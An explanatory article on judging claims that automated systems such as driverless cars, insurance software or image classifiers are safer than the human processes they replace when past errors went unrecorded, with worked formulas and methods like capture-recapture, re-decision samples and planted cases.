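# Claims that an automated system is safer than the process it replaces, when the old errors were never recorded

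## What "safer than before" claims, and what missing records do to it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It concludes from such comparisons that its software is already making the roads there safer.

A comparative safety claim is a claim that a new system causes less harm or error than the process it replaces, for the same work. Companies and public agencies make such claims for software that drives cars, reads medical scans or works out who owes money to the state. The old process may have been one person, an office full of people or an earlier piece of software. These claims matter because a system that makes mistakes may still be worth having if the old process made more. Supporting such a claim requires an error rate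 for the old process, and in many fields nobody kept one. Even where some of the old errors were counted, the number of unrecorded errors can determine whether the new system is an improvement at all.

### What the claim needs

Waymo says comparing crash rates comes down to "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the automated cars, and crashes and miles for human drivers. More generally, a comparative safety claim needs an error count and an exposure for each side. Exposure is the amount of work over which errors are counted, such as miles driven or cases decided. The claim also requires that both sides do comparable work and that the same definition of error applies to both.

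Any of these can be missing. No national rule in the United States requires companies to publish how far their driverless cars travel (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), and most publish little or nothing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and so can cover every company that files federal crash reports. But this comparison cannot show whether the automated cars crash more or less often than people do.

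Applying the same definition of error to both systems is harder than it sounds. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An automated fleet normally counts its own crashed vehicles. Comparing its rate with the 1.9 rather than the 3.3 makes the fleet look far worse than it is, even if every entry in both databases is correct.

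A safety comparison also requires comparable work. In Waymo's own figures, the human injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so where the cars are driven matters a great deal. The same problem is less visible in office work. Many American health insurers require doctors to get approval before a treatment, which is called prior authorization, and some exempt doctors whose requests they almost always approve. The remaining requests come from doctors with weaker approval records, so an insurer's approval rate may drop even though it decides each case exactly as before. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) raises this complication for comparisons between insurers.

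The reference system is the existing process whose error rate serves as the standard. It is usually, but not always, the process being replaced. Waymo's cars do the work of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, yet the company compares them with all drivers in the area, because no public source gives crashes and miles for professional drivers separately. If professional drivers crash less than the average motorist, the cars' safety advantage over the drivers they displace could be smaller than their advantage over traffic in general. In other research Waymo has used a stricter reference, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. It cannot turn that model into a crash rate per mile, since nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The benchmark is the figure used in the comparison, and it may already contain estimates. Waymo's benchmark of 3.77, for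 instance, includes an allowance for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

Three other claims sound similar but need different evidence. One is the absolute safety claim that a system keeps harm within some limit, regardless of how any other process performs. Waymo treats this separately from the comparative claim. Its crash comparison concerns the cars' effect on the status quo, while its safety case, a structured argument that the system carries no unreasonable risk, addresses whether they are "safe enough". A system can be safer than a very dangerous old process and still exceed any sensible limit, or stay within the limit and be less safe than an excellent predecessor. Missing records of the old process weaken only the comparative claim.

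When an AI model scores "at human level" on a test, the score compares it with a person. A comparative safety claim compares it with the whole process that person works in, which can be better or worse than the person alone. People taking a test work alone on tidy questions, while at work they may have incomplete files, but also a colleague to ask and a supervisor who catches some of their slips. Conditions differ for the model too. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that a controlled test fixes the task, the population of cases and the way of measuring, whereas systems in use meet shifting users and conditions.

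Finally, a developer may argue that a system adds little risk to what is already available, for example that a chatbot's advice on a dangerous subject gives a reader hardly more than a library would. The chatbot doesn't replace the library, so the claim is about how much harm, if any, it adds to the harm that already occurs.

### How unequal recording distorts the comparison

A comparison that has all its parts can still fail if the two error counts come from records of unequal completeness. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) call differences in crash reporting one of the biggest challenges in comparing automated cars with human drivers. Their *RAVE Checklist* is a set of fifteen recommendations from a working group of academics, insurers and companies.

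Call the share of a process's true errors that enter its records its recording rate. A process that makes 1,000 errors and has a recording rate of 10% leaves 100 errors on file. In general, recorded errors equal true errors times the recording rate. Write that down for the new system and for the old process, over the same exposure, and divide one by the other:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (new recording rate ÷ old recording rate)

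where both ratios are new errors over old errors. Two invented cases, each per 100,000 decisions, show how far the recorded ratio can stray.

| | True errors | Recording rate | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, old process | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Case A, new system | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Case B, old process | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Case B, new system | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |

In case A, the new system makes half as many errors as the old process, but its recording rate is nine times as high, so the records show 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 times as many errors. In case B, the new system makes 50% more errors than the old process, but its recording rate is only two fifths of the old rate. The records show 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 times as many errors, so the new system looks 40% safer.

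If the two recording rates are equal, they cancel in the formula, and the comparison is correct even when both processes leave nine errors in ten unrecorded. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* tests this by simulation. When the records missed equal shares of disease cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and contained no false cases, the estimated effect was between 1.01 and 1.03 times the true one. When they caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the factor was 1.09, and with the two percentages exchanged it was 0.96. These distortions are small, but so is the gap in recording rates. The gap between an automated system and the people it replaces can be much larger, since automation tends to change who or what does the recording. Software may log every event that people used to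 let pass, or it may remove the clerk who used to notice when something had gone wrong.

The formula assumes that nobody records a correct decision as an error. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018), from whose definitions the formula follows, also covers the case where this assumption fails. Suppose both processes record all their true errors but also flag 1% of their correct decisions by mistake. With 1,000 true errors in 100,000 decisions, the old process gains 990 false entries. A new system with 500 true errors in the same number of decisions gains 995. The records then contain 1,990 errors for the old process and 1,495 for the new system, a ratio of 0.75 when the true ratio is 0.5. VanderWeele and Li prove that in the general case, if the new system is in fact no worse than the old process, the true ratio is at most the recorded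 ratio divided by the smaller of the ratio of the recording rates and the ratio of the false-entry rates.

Case A has real counterparts. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) studied blood clots in the veins, a common measure of hospital quality. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often but had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for the patients' risks. Clot rates also rose with the use of imaging, and the paper concluded that hospitals that scanned more found more clots. Part of that association might instead arise because doctors order more scans where patients have more clots. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of patients with head injuries, found a similar pattern. The recorded clot rate was 5.5% where doctors scanned only on suspicion, 15.1% where they scanned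 everyone on the seventh day, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. The two higher figures come from one group of patients each, so differences between the patients may explain some of the spread. The review also reports that routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins without reducing the number that reach the lungs. Some of the extra findings may therefore matter little to the patient, which again raises the question of what should count as an error.

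*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a 2018 analysis by Banerjee and colleagues, who compared 42 California collision reports involving early self-driving cars with national crash data. They estimated that the automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile. But California required self-driving car companies to report damage of any amount, while human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if the damage reaches about $1,000. Some of the gap must come from this difference in reporting rules, but nobody can work out how much from the two counts alone.

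A single institution's recording rate can also drift over time. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, has twice checked how much patient harm hospitals' own incident systems capture. In 2012 it found that they missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget. In the later review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%), missed 49%, and left it unclear whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. So the recording rate rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%. The rate of harm itself changed little, from 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) in October 2008 to a quarter in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*.

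With those numbers, the formula puts recorded harm in 2018 at between 2.3 and 3.4 times the 2008 level. This is a rough estimate because it uses the share of patients harmed in place of the number of events. Still, anyone who used incident reports to judge a hospital technology introduced in those years would have concluded that it had more than doubled the harm. Looking only at serious cases would not have helped, because hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

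Case B is probably more dangerous, if only because fewer people have a reason to question it. Operators will look for the flaw in a comparison that makes their system look bad, but they have no such motive when it makes the system look good. Lin and colleagues observe that operators often hold the most complete data and also have an interest in the result. The hospital data contain a mild example. According to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review, teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events, a larger share than other hospitals, so a ranking by incident reports would make them look safer by comparison than they are.

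### Three kinds of unrecorded error

Errors go unrecorded for different reasons, and the reason determines how they could be found. People notice some errors but do not report them, as when a driver scrapes a parked car and leaves. Other errors go undiscovered because the right answer is uncertain, as when a radiologist passes a scan with a faint shadow on it and no later test settles what the shadow was. A process can also count an error as correct under its own rules. In Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, a calculation could follow the official method exactly and produce a debt that the person did not owe. Surveying drivers could reveal the scrape, and a second, more careful reading of the scan might catch the shadow. Finding the false debt requires a standard from outside the process, because everyone who rechecks the calculation by the same method will get the same figure.

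The hospital review gives a rough estimate of the relative sizes of the three, because inspectors asked staff why they had not captured each missed event. For 46% of the missed events, staff did not consider the event harm and called it a known complication or side effect. For another 16% (18% in Fierce Healthcare's account), the hospital's criteria did not require a report, and several hospitals wanted reports only of serious injury or death. The hospital's own rules or habits therefore treated over 60% of the missed events as acceptable. Staff found another 20% hard to distinguish from the underlying disease, so the right answer was uncertain. Staff agreed that they should have captured the event in only 8% of cases. They gave these reasons in 2023 for patients discharged in 2018, and "known complication" is a convenient explanation for a hospital. Even so, simple failure to report, which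 most people picture when they hear of missing records, was a small part of the total.

Harm can also occur without error. The inspectors judged nearly half of the 2008 events preventable, so more than half involved no avoidable mistake by their standard.

One disputed event from these reviews seems to belong to two kinds at once. A patient with a broken ankle became lethargic from opioid painkillers, and the inspectors decided that less aggressive pain treatment would probably have prevented it. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, an opinion column, objects that the doctors had followed the standard of care, and asks what people would have said if the doctors had left the patient in pain. If the hospital filed no report, one could say either that nobody discovered the error because the right dose was uncertain, or that the hospital's rules counted the treatment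 as correct.

An error was undiscovered if more facts or a more careful judge would change the verdict under the existing rule. If only a different rule would change it, the process counted the error as correct. In the ankle case, the staff could see the lethargy, and its cause was known. The inspectors and the columnist disagree about how much drowsiness is acceptable in exchange for pain relief, and examining the patient further would not settle that. So the event, if it was an error at all, is one that the process counted as correct. The same lethargy would have been the trace of an undiscovered error if the hospital's rule had been "the lowest dose that controls the pain" and nobody had been able to tell what that dose was for this patient.

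The classification therefore depends on whose standard applies, and a comparison has to use the same standard for both sides. If a dosing program were judged by the inspectors' standard and doctors by the hospital's, the program would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its dosing.

### Complaints, appeals and empty logs

Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for an error log, as prior authorization shows. They are tempting to use when nobody kept a log because someone has usually counted them, and each one came from a person who thought something had gone wrong.

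According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the private insurers that cover many Medicare patients refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions, at least partly. That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals. Counting each reversal as an error, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unchallenged refusal was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. We can't assume that the 80.7% reversal rate applies to the unchallenged refusals, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. The true share could also be below 9%, since a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked some paperwork. These figures also leave out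 the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full. Some of those approvals may have been mistakes too, but a patient who receives a treatment has no reason to appeal.

The readiness to appeal varies as well. Patients of one large insurer, Kaiser, challenged 1.6% of refusals, and those of another, CVS Health, 19.9%, so equal numbers of wrongful refusals at the two companies would leave very different numbers of appeals on record. What happens after an appeal depends on the rules that govern it. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans, but 47% in managed plans under Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and HHS OIG has suggested that this leads plans to review their own decisions more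 carefully first.

Appeals have a recording rate too, and it is low, unknown and easy to change by accident. A new system that explains its decisions less clearly, or sends them to people less able to object, will draw fewer appeals per error and so look safer. A well-publicised algorithm might draw more complaints than the clerks did for the same mistakes.

Lawsuits are also a poor record of past errors. According to *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, only a minority of patients injured by negligent care file a claim, many claims that involve an error end without payment, and some end in payment although nobody has identified an error.

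In the extreme case, the old process has no recorded errors, so the recorded ratio requires dividing by zero, and a new system with a single logged error looks infinitely worse. People more often make the opposite mistake and read an empty log as a clean record. Suppose each case goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and *r* is the recording rate. The chance that *n* cases leave no recorded error is (1 − *re*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *re* is about 3/*n*. With 1,000 cases and a perfect recording rate, an empty log is good evidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. With a recording rate of 10%, that limit rises to about 3%. With a recording rate of zero, there is no limit, because the log would be empty even if every case had gone wrong.

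A reported zero is informative only if there is a separate reason to believe that errors would have come to light. Insurers that publish a 0% success rate for appeals do not have to disclose whether they rejected every appeal or received none, and KFF notes that without the underlying numbers, a true zero looks the same as missing data. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, and they accepted that zero because a death would have attracted heavy press attention. Nothing comparable would expose a wrongly refused course of physiotherapy, so an insurer's zero needs other support.

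## How to estimate errors that nobody recorded

When the old process left an empty or incomplete log, its errors have to be estimated from people's memories, a second set of records, the old case files, or a new test of the people who did the work. All of these miss some errors too. When the estimate is used to compare the old process with the new system, whether it is too high or too low matters as much as how far off it is. An estimate that is certainly too low can still show that the old process was worse, but one that may be too high cannot.

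### Surveys and spot checks

The simplest correction is to survey people. Interviewers might ask a random sample of drivers how many crashes they had last year and how many of those they reported. If the drivers reported 40%, dividing the number of recorded crashes by 0.4 gives an estimate of the true number. Waymo's human benchmark makes this kind of adjustment for unreported injury crashes.

The method assumes that people noticed their errors, remember them and will admit to them. People probably forget unreported errors more easily than reported ones, which makes the recording rate look too high and the estimate too low. When the recording rate is low, even a small mistake in it also changes the estimate a lot. If a survey puts the rate at 10% when it is really 5%, the estimate will be half the true number of errors.

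A survey is no help when the people affected don't know that anything went wrong, or that it counted as an error, so someone has to check for errors directly. In *Trust but verify*, a study of Zimbabwe's male circumcision programme, reviewers at six clinics tracked complications among new patients alongside the clinics' routine reporting, and found higher rates than the routine reports showed. The researchers applied those rates to 95% of the clinics' operations over three years and estimated that staff had missed 3,431 complications, with a 95% range from 1,483 to 8,070. Using a single average rate of 4.62% for all six clinics gave an estimate of 3,032. Both estimates assume that complications were as common in the unchecked years as they were during the months of review, and the range accounts only for chance.

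The clinics also show that a recording rate applies only to the set of records it was measured for. Over three months in 2016, one clinic's own register listed five complications, its ministry forms listed two, and the national database listed none. An adjustment calculated for the register would be far too small for the database.

### Two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture estimates the total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They net some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

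Suppose reviewer A goes through a batch of old decisions and finds 60 errors. Reviewer B goes through the same batch and finds 50, of which 30 are also on A's list. B has found half of A's errors. If B catches half of all errors, then B's 50 are half of the total, and the total is 100. In general:

estimated total = (errors on list A × errors on list B) ÷ errors on both lists

The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 errors. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so both reviewers missed about 20. By this estimate, A recorded 60% of all errors and B recorded 50%.

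The weak step is inferring that B found half of all errors because B found half of the errors A found. This holds only if the errors A found are no easier for B to find than the rest, and usually they are easier. If the batch also contained 40 errors too well hidden for either reviewer to find, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 140.

Errors that are merely hard to find also make the estimate too low. For example, suppose there are 100 errors, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer finds 45 + 5 = 50 errors, and on average they share 40.5 + 0.5 = 41. The estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or 61. Since their two lists contain 59 different errors, the reviewers would conclude that they had found nearly everything, when they had missed 41.

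The estimate can also be too high. If B also lists 10 correct decisions as errors, they match nothing on A's list, and the formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 30 = 120. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that when only one list contains false entries, they inflate the total by a factor of 1/p, where p is the share of that list's entries that are real. Here p is 50/60, so the factor is 1.2.

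Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues (2012), in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, used the method to estimate a year's road deaths in the Lilongwe district of Malawi. Police had recorded 143 deaths and the central hospital 97, with 36 on both lists. The simple formula gives 385, and the usual correction for small numbers lowers that to the 380 they reported, with a 95% range from 298 to 463. The two lists together held 204 deaths, so by this estimate another 176 were on neither list, and the police had recorded 38% of all the deaths.

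Samuel and colleagues' main difficulty was deciding which records described the same person. Most of the victims on the hospital's list were dead on arrival, many were unidentified, and 46 records gave no age. They accepted a match if sex, age, cause, place and time roughly agreed, and allowed one of these to be missing. When they required age to match, the estimated death rate rose from about 0.2 per 1,000 people a year to between 0.45 and 0.59. They also split the deaths by sex, type of road user, number of victims and number of vehicles, to allow for the lists covering different kinds of crash, but the estimated total only varied between 364 and 396.

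The World Health Organization estimated a rate of 0.236 per 1,000 for Malawi, using a statistical model based on other countries' data. Samuel and colleagues took the agreement as a sign that both methods were accurate. It somewhat supports their looser matching rule, but under the stricter rule the two estimates would have differed by a factor of about two.

### Deciding old cases again

A re-decision sample is a random sample of past cases that someone decides again, with more time or better information than the original decision-maker had. The share of original decisions that turn out wrong, multiplied by the number of past cases, estimates the total number of errors. Because the sample is random, it includes cases that nobody questioned, which complaints and appeals leave out.

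In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, reviewers checked the same 350 hospital records using two methods. Between them, they found 160 adverse events in 105 of the records, or 30%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 25% to 35%. The choice of method also affected the first stage, where reviewers sent 111 records on to a doctor using one method and 132 using the other. Rare errors need much larger samples. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 350 has a 70% chance of containing no errors.

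The method assumes that the second decision is right. Rates from record review depend heavily on how confident reviewers are and how much they agree, according to *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*. Hindsight also makes errors look more obvious than they were. When radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of women who later turned out to have breast cancer, they call 10% to 35% of the cancers "missed", depending partly on whether they know about the later diagnosis (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Hiding the outcome and the original decision from the reviewer removes most of this problem.

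A second review doesn't help if the file is incomplete or if the reviewer applies the same mistaken rule as the original decision-maker. The second decision will repeat the first one's error, and the estimate will be too low.

### Several people, one case

A noise audit measures how far several professionals disagree when they independently decide the same case, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

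The best-known example comes from an insurance company, where about 50 employees read the same case and each put a dollar value on it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the exercise in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). The measure was the difference between two people's figures, divided by their average. Premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, for instance, differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, a difference of 55%. The median difference was also 55% among the company's underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% among its claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

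How often officials disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. If two officials give opposite answers to a yes-or-no case that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if pairs of officials disagree on 20% of cases, their average error rate is at least 10%. The same reasoning works for amounts. In the example above, the two quotes missed the right premium by at least $3,000 on average, whatever that premium was.

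The true error rate may be far above the minimum that an audit of this kind estimates, because the audit cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all the caseworkers in a department applied the same wrong formula, the audit would find no disagreement between them.

Disagreement between reviewers also doesn't establish a minimum error rate if the case has no single right answer. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. It attributed only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable habits of individual reviewers, such as harshness. Most of the rest was linked to the particular application or left unexplained. The paper points out that some disagreement reflects legitimate differences over debatable proposals, so counting all disagreement as error would make the old process look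 worse than it was.

Discussion does not reliably bring experts' estimates closer together. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated disease risks for birds that conservationists planned to release. Their best guesses differed by between 94% and 151% on average, depending on the disease. The differences grew for nine of the 20 quantities they estimated and shrank for seven between the first and second rounds of a procedure that included discussion.

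### Planted cases

One way to estimate unrecorded errors is to plant test cases with known answers in people's ordinary work. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns or bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and logs whether the screener reacts. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats and missed 12%.

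The miss rate for planted threats applies to real ones only if the planted threats look real and are about as hard to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The ratings implied that 34% of planted images had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. Screeners who can spot a fake will catch more fakes than real bombs, so the 12% miss rate is probably too low.

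Planted images also test only one step, the reading of the screen. In 2015, undercover testers in the United States got weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, Fortune (2015) reported. Unlike ordinary passengers, the testers were trying to avoid detection. GAO's *Aviation Security*, by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that these tests covered the checkpoint's technology and procedures as well as the screeners. Software that only reads X-ray images should therefore be compared with the screeners' miss rate, and a fully automated checkpoint with the miss rate of the whole checkpoint.

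Even planted errors can go unrecorded. GAO found it necessary to recommend that American airports send their complete planted-image results to the national database.

The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues also used planted cases. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. Nearly half of the cancers missed in the clinic were ones that all six found in the laboratory.

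The rarity of cancer is a likely explanation for the higher miss rate in the clinic, where only about 1% of cases had cancer, even counting the planted ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of cases with a target fell from half to 1%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but as Evans and colleagues argue, people should if anything try harder when they believe the patients are real.

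The 30% is the miss rate for the 50 cancers, which a radiologist had chosen to cover a range of difficulty. Some came from scans that an earlier reader had passed as normal. A different selection would have given a different rate, so the 30% is not the hospital's ordinary miss rate.

### Testing people afresh

If no useful records or files survive, evaluators can still test the people who do the work, or people like them, on a new set of cases. This assumes that they perform in the test as they do at work, which the radiologists did not. A program that missed 20% of those cancers would have missed more than the radiologists did in the laboratory but fewer than they did in the clinic.

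The most quoted human error rate in AI comes from a fresh test. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the yearly competition based on it, programs had five guesses to name what a picture showed, from a list of 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) put the human error rate at 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result to surpass humans on the task.

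The 5.1% human error rate came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100 and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of the second person's errors happened because they had not considered the right category among the thousand. On the 204 images that both people labelled, both were wrong 2.4% of the time. The human error rate could therefore have been 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%, depending on whether the standard was a pair of people, a practised person or a less practised one. Sampling error alone makes the 5.1% uncertain by about one percentage point either way.

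The task suited machines in one respect, since it included more than 120 kinds of dog. Confusion between similar species and breeds caused 37% of the better annotator's errors. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned that its result did not mean machines saw better than people in general. Researchers who later tested people more carefully found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. Even so, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

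Human baselines remain poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one mentioned a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter, with 153 participants and 960 questions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question answered 66.9% correctly, while those who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. On one of the ten tests, the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than the people with limited viewing time, and six scored higher than those with unlimited time. Kang and colleagues recommend using unlimited viewing, with the question shown first, as the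 standard reference, and giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. For questions about fine detail, people should be able to zoom in, or researchers should report that the screen limited them.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives similar advice for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Developers should state how many people took the human test, under what conditions, and how that test differed from the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and justify whatever they use instead.

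MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used a human baseline from only two reviewers, who classified reports of just 10 AI incidents. The baseline was how well the reviewers agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm, and several models did at least as well. But MIT compared the models with the answers the reviewers settled on after discussion, and each reviewer with the other's first attempt. Consensus answers usually contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt, so the models probably had the easier comparison.

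The labels treated as correct answers can be wrong too. Russakovsky and colleagues found mistaken labels on about five of their 1,500 images. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that noise in the labels changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

### Running both processes at once

While the old process still exists, the best evidence comes from running it and the new system on the same cases and checking both sets of answers the same way. The ImageNet test did this on a small scale. The better human annotator and GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, labelled the same 1,500 images. Both were right on 1,352 and both were wrong on 30. On the remaining 118, the person was right 72 times and the program 46 times.

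The program's error rate was 1.7 percentage points (26 images) higher than the person's, and this difference comes entirely from the 118 images that only one of them got wrong. When two processes give yes-or-no answers to the same cases, an auditor can find out which is better by checking only the cases on which they disagree. Errors that both make cancel out of the difference, even if nobody finds them, but they do affect the ratio. The program made 102 errors to the person's 76, or 1.3 times as many. Without the shared errors, the ratio would be 72 to 46, or 1.6.

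The comparison is fair only if each process runs without access to the other's answer and the auditor doesn't know which process gave which answer. The comparison is also limited because only one of the two decisions can take effect. If a clerk refuses a loan that the software would have granted, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign each case to the old process or the new one, each process handles its own cases to the end, and the same people check all the outcomes by the same method. Some trials of AI in cancer screening work this way. The checking has to stay identical throughout. Otherwise, the process whose cases are checked more will appear to make more errors, just as some hospitals found more clots because they scanned more.

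Random assignment also needs many cases when errors are rare. Suppose the old process gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and the new system one in 2,000. A trial would need about 47,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### Why errors seem to rise when logging starts

Once somebody starts looking for errors, the number recorded goes up even if the work is as good as before. If the share of errors that get recorded rises from 10% to 60%, the recorded count will be six times as high with no change in performance. True errors would have to fall by 83% for the recorded count to stay level. One of the Zimbabwean clinics recorded zero complications on every form for three months, so its count could not fall any further.

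New systems often come with new logging, which makes it hard to tell a change in errors from a change in recording. An organisation can separate the two by switching on the logging some months earlier, while people still do the work. This provides a benchmark for the old process, with errors recorded at roughly the same rate as under the new system. Staff who know about the log may be more careful than before, so the benchmark may slightly understate the old error rate.

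### The break-even recording rate

Often none of these methods gives a figure for the old process that everyone would accept. The claim may not need one. Over the same exposure, let *R* be the old process's recorded errors, *r* its unknown recording rate, and *T* the new system's true errors. The old process made *R* ÷ *r* errors, so the new system is safer if *T* is less than *R* ÷ *r*. Rearranged, that means *r* must be less than *R* ÷ *T*, and so:

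break-even recording rate = old recorded errors ÷ new true errors

The new system is safer if the old process recorded less than this share of its errors, and less safe if it recorded more.

In the invented case A, the old process had 100 recorded errors per 100,000 decisions and the new system actually made 500, so the two error rates are equal if the old process recorded 20% of its errors. If it recorded less than that, the new system makes fewer errors, and a rough estimate of the recording rate may be enough to settle the dispute.

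Suppose reviewers decide 2,000 of the old cases again and find 20 errors. Allowing for chance, the old process made between 610 and 1,540 errors per 100,000 decisions. That range is too wide to show how much safer the new system is. But it means the old process recorded between 6% and 16% of its errors, which is below the break-even rate, so the new system is safer. This conclusion would be stronger if the reviewers missed some errors, and weaker if they counted correct decisions as wrong.

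The new system's figures need the same scrutiny. If its recording rate might be as low as 70% rather than 90%, its 450 recorded errors could mean that 643 occurred. The break-even rate then falls to 15.6%, which is inside the range for the old process, so the figures don't settle which is safer. Showing that a new system is safer requires a minimum estimate of the old errors and a maximum estimate of the new ones. Doubtful cases should therefore count as errors for the new system but not for the old process.

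Some of the methods above supply such limits on much weaker assumptions than a full estimate requires. In Lilongwe, the police and hospital lists together held 204 different deaths, of which the police had recorded 143, so the police recorded at most 70% of all deaths. This holds even if the two lists are not independent, as long as the researchers missed no matches. That limit would settle any comparison with the police figures whose break-even rate is above 70%. Similarly, if officials disagree with each other on 20% of cases that have a right answer, at least one of the two is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. A system with an error rate certainly below 10% therefore makes fewer errors than they do on average, even if nobody knows their exact error rate.

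If the new system actually makes fewer errors than the old process recorded, the break-even rate is above 100%. The new system is then safer no matter how many errors the old process failed to record, provided the recorded errors were real.

| Method | Main assumption | Usual direction of error in estimating the old process's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-based adjustment | People noticed the errors, remember them and admit them | Too low |
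| Capture–recapture | An error on one list is no likelier than others to be on the second | Too low if the same errors are hard for both; too high with missed matches or false entries |
| Re-decision sample | The second decision is right | Too low if the file is incomplete or the rule is wrong; too high with hindsight |
| Noise audit | Each case has one right answer | Too low, because shared errors stay hidden |
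| Planted cases | Planted cases look like real ones and are as hard | Too low if people recognise them; too high if they are unusually hard |
| Fresh test | People perform in the test as they do at work | Too low where the work involves rare targets; too high if people lack practice or their usual tools |
| Both processes at once, or random assignment | The same checks apply to both sides | No fixed direction; unequal checking favours the side with fewer checks |

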